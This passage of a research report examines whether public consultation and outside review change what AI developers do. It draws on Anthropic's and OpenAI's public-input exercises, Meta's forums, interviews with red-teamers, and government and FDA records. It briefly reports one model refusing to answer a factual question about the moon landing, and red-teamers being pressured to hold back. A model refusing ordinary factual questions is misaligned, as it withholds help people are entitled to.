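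Finally, three researchers merged similar statements by hand so that repeated ideas would not get extra weight. The team then reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A company would be unlikely to have written some of the principles itself, such as choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

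About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Its principles were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

### How the public's model behaved

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps. Few other attempts to measure outside influence have such a good comparison, because here the developer also built the model it would have had without public input.

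The two models had almost identical abilities. The public's model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of language understanding, and Anthropic's scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2% respectively. People who compared the models' answers side by side found them about equally helpful. Their ratings for harm differed slightly, by a barely statistically significant amount. It is unclear which model did better on harm, because Huang and colleagues call the measure harmlessness in their text and harmfulness in their table.

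The main improvement was in social bias. The researchers used a test called BBQ to see whether the model relied on stereotypes when it didn't have enough information to answer a question. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

On questions from opinion surveys, the public's model also matched the views of every American political group slightly less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it more often declined to give political opinions, as the public's principles of impartiality would suggest.

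The public's principles seem to have had the opposite effect on answers about factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the scientific consensus that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it doesn't show which principle caused which change. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The improvement on disability fits the accessibility principle, but several fairness principles could also have contributed. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary between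 training runs.

### From the experiment to Claude

The instructions told participants that Anthropic would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that participants would play a part in decision-making at a leading AI lab. Anthropic did train a model on the rules, but this experimental model may not have been one that customers used. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise as a way to explore how democratic processes can influence AI development, which is a much weaker commitment.

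At least one principle from the exercise reached a deployed model. When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it credited this research in the model card for a principle added to Claude's constitution that encourages respect for disability rights. The change was small and probably easy for Anthropic to make.

Other principles are much harder to trace to the public's input. About half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution, so Claude's honesty and respectfulness are not evidence that Anthropic acted on the votes. The constitution published in January 2026 is even harder to compare with the public's ideas, because it explains the company's values at length in prose, whereas the earlier one listed short rules for choosing between answers. A passage in it might closely resemble something the participants wrote, but Anthropic's staff could easily have reached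 the same view themselves, so an explicit credit, like the one for the disability principle, is better evidence than a resemblance.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 survey

OpenAI began by paying other people to develop ways of consulting the public. From May 2023, its Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's collective alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. Their pilot projects included video discussions, public audits of AI models and mathematical ways to guarantee fair representation. The grants could improve how companies consult the public, but they did not test whether OpenAI would act on the answers.

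The 2025 survey was more closely tied to a decision because it concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, which excluded much of the world's population.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI used AI-written prompts, based on twelve principles from its Model Spec, about subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. Participants did not read the Spec itself.

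To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, read the document and rank the same answers by it. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

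The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from human preference data, so it might agree with people even where the Spec gives little guidance. People may also like an answer without endorsing the rule that led to it, and may object to the answers that rule produces in other cases.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model generated new wording, and OpenAI selected whatever brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and OpenAI used an AI model to check whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught some points that the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not take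 the final proposals back to the participants, who might not have recognised them as their own.

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

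A consultancy's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), sets out three outcomes of the review, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual political targeting |
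| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

OpenAI adopted a modest change. The old wording already allowed persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording keeps that limit, specifies content for "an unspecified or broad audience", and adds that the rule applies to any politician, party or campaign.

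OpenAI seems to have been right to refuse tailored political content. Someone who reads a single tailored message may find it more relevant, but they can't tell from it what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to every voter. OpenAI also pointed out that the study measured individual preferences and did not necessarily capture wider social effects.

Erotica was different because OpenAI had already intended to allow it, and the survey gave that plan public support. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, and its wellbeing council later raised both concerns. A company that consults both the public and experts may get approval from one and a warning from the other, and can then choose which to emphasise.

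None of these three decisions required OpenAI to give up anything it wanted. It clarified a rule, refused a risky request and delayed a feature for its own reasons. Because the review also considered changes already under way, readers can't tell from the adopted wording how much the survey changed. OpenAI did give reasons for what it turned down, which many organizations never do after a consultation.

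### From opinions to a model's behaviour

In January 2026 Hitzig and colleagues published the opinions from the survey as a dataset called CoVal. For 986 prompts, it lists what participants thought a good answer should do or avoid, with ratings. The full version keeps conflicting opinions, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible points per prompt.

The shorter version is easier to use but leaves out some of the disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one point calling for relevant Islamic context and another calling for no moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

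The researchers tested the lists on new answers with 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original survey. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about three quarters of pairs. OpenAI could use them to measure how much a new model's answers differ from what these participants wanted, though it would still have to decide how much that difference matters.

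Even after OpenAI adopts a rule, its models may not follow it. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind the Spec or teach something inconsistent with it. At the same time, the company published tests to measure how well its models follow the Spec. Someone tracing a public suggestion through to the models' behaviour could therefore look for a change in the Spec and then in the test results.

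OpenAI also says it has made many changes to the Spec because of public feedback. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments give final approval. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) committed to the principle that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped. Under the company's procedure, however, the public can comment but has no part in the approval.

### Meta's Community Forums

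The participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises never discussed the issues with one another. Meta tried a slower method, the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of people answer questions, discuss the subject and then answer the questions again. The second answers should be better informed, which could have helped with subjects such as tailored political content.

In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what principles should guide AI chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). Meta sponsored the forum, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a public policy and behavioural science consultancy, designed and ran it with the lab. In its full report, the lab (2024) also compared participants with a control group, which helps separate the effect of the discussions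 from the effect of news events.

NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a net change of about 18 of the 393 Americans. Participants from the other countries were more positive than the Americans at the start and also became more positive.

That result is convenient for a company that sells AI products, but Meta can learn little from it about how to design them. The participants' ratings of specific proposals are more useful because a designer could follow or reject them.

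The next forum, in October 2024, involved 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. This time Meta asked about AI *agents*, systems that can carry out tasks for a user. One of the two main questions was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" The question was worded as if agents should do this, so a participant who didn't want them to act unprompted would have had to dispute the question itself.

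Product decisions are hard to trace to either forum. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta's governance director writes that the company is publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can benefit. Meta says elsewhere that its forums can provide "rich insights for our product and policy development". The Behavioural Insights Team calls the recommendations "concrete and actionable". None of these statements identifies a feature that Meta changed, delayed or dropped.

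Deliberative polling has played a role in constitutional changes in Mongolia, according to Democracy Technologies, so the method itself is probably not the problem. What the organiser has agreed to do with the results matters more. The members of a forum go home when it ends, so they are in a much weaker position than Meta's Oversight Board to ask what became of their advice.

### Behaviour and development

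Public input can be made specific enough for developers to use in training. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public votes to train a working model with no measurable loss of ability, and OpenAI developed a way to compare thousands of opinions with an existing set of rules. A company that wanted to give the public more control over its models' behaviour could start with these methods.

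A less favourable reading is that these exercises only let the public influence how a chatbot answers. Participants did not decide whether a company should build a more powerful one, when it should release it, or which governments and businesses could use it. Huang and colleagues themselves warned that their method did not cover organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from them or by seeming suitable for them.

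Both readings are largely right, though "manners" understates the stakes of these rules. A rule about political persuasion could affect elections, and one about suicidal users could affect whether someone gets help. Because so many people use the same few chatbots, even a small change in how a model responds can matter a lot. The public has good reason to want a say in these rules, even if it has no say in developers' other decisions.

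People can support a model's rules without supporting the decision to build the model. Someone who votes for an honest chatbot may also think the company is moving too fast, and neither Polis votes on rules nor rankings of four answers would record that opinion. If a developer cited such an exercise as evidence of public support for its wider plans, that would be participation-washing, even if the developer had followed every rule the participants chose.

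Developers could reply that a survey of 1,000 people is a poor way to make decisions about development. Launch dates depend on confidential information and on what competitors are doing, and participants might not have time to learn enough about either. Elected governments also have a better claim to decide whether some models are too dangerous to release. These are good reasons not to let a company's own survey settle the matter, but much weaker reasons not to consult the public, because a developer could ask people about the conditions for a release and still make the final decision itself, as it does with rules of behaviour.

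Public input on a model's behaviour can also be expensive for a developer to follow. If participants wanted a chatbot to discourage people from spending hours talking to it, the rule would be easy to write into a constitution, but it might reduce how much people use the product. A developer that adopted it would be giving the public more influence than one that asked about a launch date and ignored the answer. The adopted changes described here, a principle on disability rights and a clearer rule on political content, probably cost their developers very little.

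Published results show how developers handled the answers they received, but not which questions they decided against asking. The organisers are more likely to know whether anyone suggested asking about slowing down or cancelling a product, and why participants were never asked.

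## Interviews and surveys of people who run or take part in consultation

Six studies published since 2023 draw on 99 interviews with people who organise participation in AI projects, attack AI models or build the tests that others use. Interviewees can describe things that companies leave out of system cards and survey reports, such as a manager hinting that testers should be less aggressive. Most spoke anonymously, so readers can seldom connect their accounts to a particular product or release.

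### Participation in 2022 and before

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people, held between September 2022 and January 2023, shortly before GPT-4's release. Nine worked at commercial AI laboratories, from start-ups to very large companies, and three were specialists in participation from universities and a non-profit. The researchers worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. They asked what staff understood by public participation, which methods they had used and what obstacles they had met.

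The staff whom Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of participation. Some considered it an obligation to society, and others thought it would help their company make products that people wanted to buy. But when asked which methods they had used, most listed methods they had heard of. They most often mentioned asking outsiders, usually subject experts rather than members of the public, for feedback on a product. Two thought that releasing a model openly might itself count as participation. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies probably did very little participation, because most of these interviewees had a known interest in the subject and should have been able to name more examples.

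The interviewees named several obstacles:

- **Cost.** Building relationships with community groups takes money and time, and few staff had the training. One interviewee wanted to do more but thought that making language models truthful would come first.
- **No clear owner.** Companies had not settled whose job participation was and did not reward it. Staff started projects when a design problem came up, and were often too busy to find colleagues who had tried something similar.
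- **Fear of exploiting people.** Some staff held back because they doubted they could give participants any real power.
- **No reason to publish.** A description of the method might give away intellectual property or make the company look bad.
- **No particular use to discuss.** People can say more about a specific product than about a general-purpose model. One company gathered members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, and found the results too unfocused to be useful.

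Anthropic and OpenAI later avoided the last problem by asking people to vote on short rules or rank answers to specific prompts. The other problems are harder to solve with better questions.

One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. If that is accurate, the company had already made its decision and wanted the public to agree with it. Groves and colleagues do not identify the company or product, or say whether the interviewee complied.

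In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. They also interviewed 12 of those authors, mostly academics. The table shows how much participants could do in the 80 projects.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
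| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Help shape the model itself, such as what it optimises for | 8 |
| Take part for the whole life of the project | 3 |
| Decide against using AI | 0 |

The zero count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a team that participants had talked out of using AI would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system, and the researchers would not have found the project. The 8 projects on scope and purpose are stronger evidence, because the search did not exclude papers of that kind.

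Of the 68 projects that used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to collect people's views, 57 met the participants only once. Meeting only once can limit participants' power and also change the result. One interviewee had asked people how a service should allocate resources. Many began by thinking about their own access, then started to weigh poverty and income, and ended with very different priorities. A team that stopped after the first question would have recorded only their initial views.

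Another interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a manager who has already held a token workshop can refuse to pay for a longer, better process.

### Whether practice has changed

Both studies describe practice before Anthropic's and OpenAI's public-input exercises. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied the wider industry more recently in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They surveyed 130 people who work on AI and then interviewed 10 of them. They recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, which makes it harder to report good intentions as actual practice.

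Of the 130 respondents, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4%, about five people, said they had involved the public. For people who were affected by the system but did not use it, the figures were 32% and 11%. Kallina and colleagues did not find that teams were significantly more likely to involve a group when their system would affect it, but with so few cases their test could easily have missed a real difference.

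The most common reason for involving outsiders was to understand their needs, which 58% selected. Only 11% wanted to give affected people some control. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which usually come after someone has decided what the system is for. None of the 10 interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with the people it would affect, but three had used outsiders' views to check whether an objective chosen by management was worth pursuing.

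Eight of the 10 said what they learned from outsiders might conflict with their company's commercial interests, and nearly half said it was hard to get colleagues to act on it. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said management cared only about the harm to the company's reputation. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much like the instruction Groves and colleagues heard about.

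This doesn't show that nothing changed between the two studies, because Kallina and colleagues asked different people different questions, and many of their respondents probably worked on ordinary business software. The leading laboratories clearly consult the public more than they did in 2022, when staff interested in public consultation could hardly name an example. To find out whether the laboratories also listen more, researchers would need to return to the same companies and ask what they did with the answers.

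### Red-teamers' accounts

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or did closely related work. More than half had under a year's experience. Most were technology company employees or university researchers. Only two worked for outside testing firms, and another was an expert brought in from outside. The study is therefore better evidence about internal testing than about external red teaming, but it shows how managers can react to an unwelcome result.

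Red teams often arrived late. Ren and colleagues count 11 cases in which testing began after the software had been built and 4 in which it began just before release. By then, engineers may have to redo months of work to fix a basic flaw. One outsourced tester said that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the testers should let the *blue team*, the engineers defending the system, win to avoid trouble later.

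Another outsourced tester described testing a system that predicted the weather. His team made up entertaining reports of weather disasters, which the leadership at first thought could promote the product on social media. The team also got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed data to the AI system. It concluded that the fault was in the system's architecture and that the defenders could not fix it. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks.

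By this one tester's account, the leadership tolerated the attacks until they exposed an expensive flaw. A manager might reply that people who had paused working sensors needed to be stopped. That would justify ending the attack, but not leaving the flaw in place.

The testers also lacked standing. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An established outside evaluator such as METR is harder to ignore, and can sometimes publish its disagreement. Outsiders may also try attacks that employees overlook. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places.

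An outside standard can give a finding more weight. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said its first results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Apple could keep the app out of its store, so the app's developer could not just declare the results good enough. Standards work less well when nobody enforces them against most companies. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety because it expected regulators to go after the least compliant.

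A standard can also narrow what testers look for. The outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and tried to get a government chatbot to repeat them. Harmful answers that used none of those words could pass. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in 22 interviews with people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Their way of thinking about risk led them to overlook who was using a model, in what setting and how. If a harm appears only in a long conversation with a distressed teenager, a developer who reduces that conversation to a single prompt may miss the harm when testing later models.

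Ren and colleagues do not report how often testers learn what happened to their findings. Some in-house testers evidently do, because they also suggest fixes and work with the engineers who make them. A contractor who leaves after submitting a report is much less likely to find out, unless the developer agrees to tell them.

Public events raise the same problem. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. It treats how organisers should use the results, who should take part and when as open questions. *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, one of the research group's funders, reports the researchers' view that red teaming can be more effective while a system is still in development. That fits what the Chinese testers said about arriving late.

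### The 98% survey

Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues of leading experts on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks). In the survey, 98% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly that laboratories should engage external red teams. Support was just as high for third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before deployment and safety limits on how people may use a model.

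These answers are about what laboratories should do, so they can't show what laboratories do with red-teaming results. A company that hired a red team, read its report and released the model unchanged would have done the red teaming the experts asked for. According to CSET, red teaming only tries to measure security and doesn't improve it. Someone at the company still has to decide to fix the problems and pay for the work.

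It is also easy to agree with a recommendation that doesn't mention any drawbacks. The survey could have asked whether a laboratory should delay a launch by two months if an outside team got past its safeguards against biological misuse. Some experts would probably have said that it depends on how hard the attack was, or whether a rival's model already gave the same help. Their answers would have shown much more clearly how much influence they wanted outsiders to have.

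The staff whom Groves and colleagues interviewed approved of public participation but had seldom seen it done. Nearly half of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees wished management would give broader involvement a higher priority.

The 98% figure still makes it hard for a laboratory that refuses to invite outside testers to claim that experts are divided about whether it should. To learn about testers' influence, a survey could ask them about the last serious flaw they reported, including who took charge of it, what changed, and whether the launch date moved.

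### What people say in private

Interviews are one of the few ways to learn about informal vetoes, such as a boss hinting on the fifth day of testing that the red team should hold back. A hint like that leaves no written record. The company could later write, truthfully, that a red team had attacked the system for a week, and readers would not know about the hint.

Interviews can also explain why a recommendation led to no change. Published documents divide recommendations into accepted and rejected, as OpenAI's did after the gpt-oss review. But staff who spoke to Groves and colleagues described companies where nobody was clearly responsible for participation. In such a company, a good suggestion may be neither accepted nor rejected because no one has the job of considering it, and it would then be missing from any published adoption rate.

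But these are small samples of people who chose to talk. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations and posted two general appeals. Twelve invitees explicitly declined, a couple of them because of burnout, and three participants would not allow quotation. Kallina and colleagues report that 80% of their interviewees, or eight people, saw a conflict with commercial interests.

These respondents' willingness to take part affects the findings in different ways. People who care about participation are more likely to know of examples, so the fact that they could name so few is fairly strong evidence that examples are rare. They are also more likely to notice and resent being overruled, which may make obstruction sound more common than it is. Nearly all of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees saw themselves as go-betweens who pressed outsiders' interests on the company, and the managers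 who overruled them might describe the same events differently.

Confidentiality makes the accounts hard to check. Groves and colleagues offered anonymity because they expected staff to be nervous about revealing commercial secrets or misconduct. Anonymity probably made people franker, but it also means no one can identify the product and see whether the company later fixed it. Outside testers bound by non-disclosure terms may be unable to talk even anonymously, though their experience matters most for judging external red teaming.

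Groves and colleagues recommend that researchers observe participation projects inside companies as they happen. An observer who was present when a finding arrived would not have to rely on one person's memory and, if the company did not act on it, could ask both the tester and the manager why. The company would have to grant access, and OpenAI's restrictions on whom its embedded assessors may talk to suggest that this would be difficult to arrange.

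## Evidence from government consultation and expert review

Governments keep better records than AI companies of what they do with outside advice. Town councils list residents' proposals, American agencies publish draft and final versions of regulations, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually has its outside advisers vote in public. Researchers have used these records to compare hundreds of pieces of advice with the decisions that followed.

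Most of this research measures an adoption rate. Only experiments come close to measuring counterfactual influence.

### Citizens' proposals in Spain

Councils that consult residents often end up with dozens of proposals, so they can pick the ones they like. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) examined how Spanish councils chose among the proposals from 39 consultations that councils in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid ran between 2007 and 2011. Some were citizen advisory councils or one-off events, and others produced long-term plans. Eight used *participatory budgeting*, in which residents decide how to spend a set part of the town's money.

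The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each consultation. In 2014 they used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to them. They dropped cases where important informants contradicted each other, which left 555 proposals.

Font and colleagues counted a proposal as implemented only if the council had acted on it, and treated formal acceptance without action as a failure. This is much stricter than Meta's way of counting its Oversight Board's recommendations. Councils fully implemented 36% of the proposals, altered or partly implemented about 32%, and rejected or abandoned about 32%. An altered proposal might be a facility built in a different part of town, or an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but got only at weekends. A council with these results could truthfully report that it had acted on two thirds of residents' proposals, even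 though it had done what they asked only about a third of the time.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a proposal or consultation affected the outcome:

| | Chance of full implementation | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Fits existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| Challenges existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
| High cost | 24% | 44% |
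| Outside funding available | 49% | 21% |
| No outside funding | 31% | 36% |
| Politicians and officials both strongly support it | 46% | 20% |
| Only one group or neither does | 17% | 50% |
| Comes from participatory budgeting | 51% | 19% |
| Comes from another kind of consultation | 30% | 36% |

Support from the council's politicians and officials was the strongest predictor of implementation. Font and colleagues think many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead even if no resident had asked for them. Proposals without strong support from both groups had only a 17% chance of full implementation, but when one succeeded, the residents' request is more likely to have made the difference.

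Interviewers asked about this support several years later, so some officials may have remembered supporting whatever the council ended up doing. If so, the study exaggerates how well support predicts the outcome. Officials also supplied much of the information about what happened to each proposal, and the worst-run consultations may have left no trace. Font and colleagues acknowledge that both problems could make councils look more responsive than they were.

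Participatory budgeting probably did well because the council had already agreed to give up the money. Selected residents often help monitor the spending too, which makes it harder for officials to quietly drop a project. Consultations also had more of their proposals implemented if they had facilitators, outside consultants and good information for participants, though only the information had a significant effect by itself. Informed residents may make more workable proposals, or a council that pays for a good consultation may have already decided to take the results seriously.

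The researchers found no significant effect of the town's size, its income, the number of consultations it had held before, or whether it had a formal plan for public participation.

The exact shares may not hold outside Spain, and most of the proposals were small. Font and colleagues also cite an older, less encouraging British survey, in which only a third of local authorities thought public participation had significantly affected their final decisions. But that survey recorded officials' general impressions, which could easily differ from what a researcher would find by tracing individual proposals.

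### Comments on American regulations

When a US federal agency wants to make a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and explain the final version. The draft shows researchers what the agency intended before most people had a chance to object.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed over 30 regulations from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Anyone could comment, but businesses had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

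That doesn't necessarily mean agencies favoured businesses unfairly. A company that has to follow a rule may know that the required equipment doesn't exist yet, and an agency should want to hear that. Companies can also afford lawyers and engineers to write their comments. The draft is also an imperfect baseline, since an agency that expects opposition might propose a stricter rule than it wants, and a company might have lobbied before the draft came out.

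A separate study of 40 regulations and 1,444 comments from interest groups found that attention from Congress constrained the groups' influence, while attention from the president did not (Yackee, 2006, *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*).

As well as submitting public comments, interest groups can ask for changes to important regulations through the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews them. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, the political scientists Haeder and Yackee found that rules changed more when groups lobbied the office more, and that the process tended to favour businesses seeking weaker protections. The centre is an advocacy group that wants less of this lobbying. If its summary is fair, a researcher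 who read only the public comments would miss some of the influence interest groups have on regulations.

Groups with less money may have more influence when they comment together. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar of the University of Texas found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially when a comment comes from a coalition of different kinds of organisation. Such a comment is harder to dismiss as serving only one industry.

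Whether agencies make changes also depends on what commenters ask for. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on regulations with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer language led to a change more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. The 42% therefore includes both edits that were easy for an agency to make and concessions that it may have resisted.

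### Mass comment campaigns

The number of comments alone seems to make little difference. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 1,000 campaigns in which organisations had their supporters send identical or nearly identical comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2012 and 2016. The EPA responded to the campaigns in limited procedural ways, but the campaigns were not associated with changes in the substance of the rules.

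An agency can acknowledge public comments without changing its decision because of them. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center found that 17 of 23 EPA rules from the same period mentioned the mass comment campaigns. The Federal Communications Commission went further in one rule, writing that nearly 4 million commenters had "informed" it, but it didn't respond to specific comments. An AI developer could make the same statement about a public survey, and readers would learn only how many people had answered.

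An agency has good reason to ignore the number of copies of a letter when the question is factual, such as whether a pollutant causes asthma at a certain concentration, because extra copies add no evidence. The case is weaker when a rule depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, since the number who object is relevant to that decision. Even so, a random sample would measure opinion much better, because organisers choose who receives the letter.

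Campaigns might also work in ways that a comparison of comments and rules can't detect. Balla and colleagues point out that the organisers may mainly want new members and donations. Campaigns may also lead elected officials to put pressure on agencies. *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns, therefore records whether each coalition got the result it wanted, then considers direct effects on an agency and indirect effects through politicians.

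### The FDA and its advisers

The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. For some decisions it convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, with some patient, consumer and industry representatives. The members discuss the evidence in public and usually vote, but the FDA doesn't have to follow their advice. This is probably the closest well-documented parallel to outside review of an AI model before release, since both concern technical evidence about whether a product is safe enough.

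Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 409 drug advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 for *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. The FDA's decisions matched 262 (88%) of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare with them.

Other studies cover different years. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 2008 to 2015, and the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* gives its main figures. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the comparison for a later period. For the most recent years, BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in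 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies.

| Period | Meetings or votes compared | FDA agreed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 (new drugs) | — | 72% | Earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues |
| 2008–2015 | 376 | 78% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 2010–2021 | 298 | 88% | Daval and colleagues |
| 2017–2021 | 88 | 85% | Chaudhry and colleagues |
| 2020–2024 | — | 84% | Jefferies, in BioSpace |
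| 2025 | 7 | 57% | Jefferies, in BioSpace |

The periods overlap and the researchers used different rules for what to count, so small differences between the rows mean little. The 2025 figure is based on seven meetings, after which the FDA approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported. With so few meetings, one different decision would have changed the rate by 14 percentage points.

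Studies appear to disagree about whether the FDA is more or less restrictive than its advisers when it departs from their advice. Between 2008 and 2015, it was more restrictive in 75% of such cases. Daval and colleagues found the opposite for new drugs. By November 2022, the FDA had gone against 25 committee votes, and in 20 of those cases it had approved a drug that the committee had voted against.

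The two studies seem to conflict mostly because they followed the drugs for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first year after each vote. One year after the votes in Daval and colleagues' data, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that committees supported and had approved 8 that they opposed. At that point, the FDA had been more cautious than the committees in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), almost the same share as in the earlier study. It later approved more of both the supported and the opposed drugs. The median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

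A company can run another trial in 700 days, so an FDA approval that seems to go against a committee's advice may rest on evidence the committee never saw. One committee voted that the FDA should defer approving the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer until trial results came in, and the FDA approved that use once it had the results. Daval and colleagues discuss the case among the disagreements, although the FDA had followed the committee's advice. Committees also advised waiting for trial results on selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived.

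For six other drugs, a committee voted against approval at a first meeting and in favour at a second, and the FDA approved all six. If the first vote led the FDA to demand better evidence, that vote had a large effect that can't be seen in the final decision. The same could happen with an AI model that a developer releases three months late after fixing problems an outside evaluator found.

### Why 88% agreement does not prove influence

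Two bodies that approve most drugs will often agree by accident. In Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs, committees supported 147 of 207 drugs and the FDA eventually approved 162. Suppose the FDA had approved the same number but chosen them without any regard to the votes or the evidence. The expected rate of agreement would be the chance that both say yes plus the chance that both say no:

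$$\frac{147}{207}\times\frac{162}{207}+\frac{60}{207}\times\frac{45}{207}\approx 0.62$$

The FDA and its advisory committees agreed on 88% of new drugs, 26 points more than chance would produce. That difference may not reflect the committees' influence, because the FDA's reviewers study the same trials, and two competent groups should usually reach the same conclusion about a drug that clearly works or clearly doesn't.

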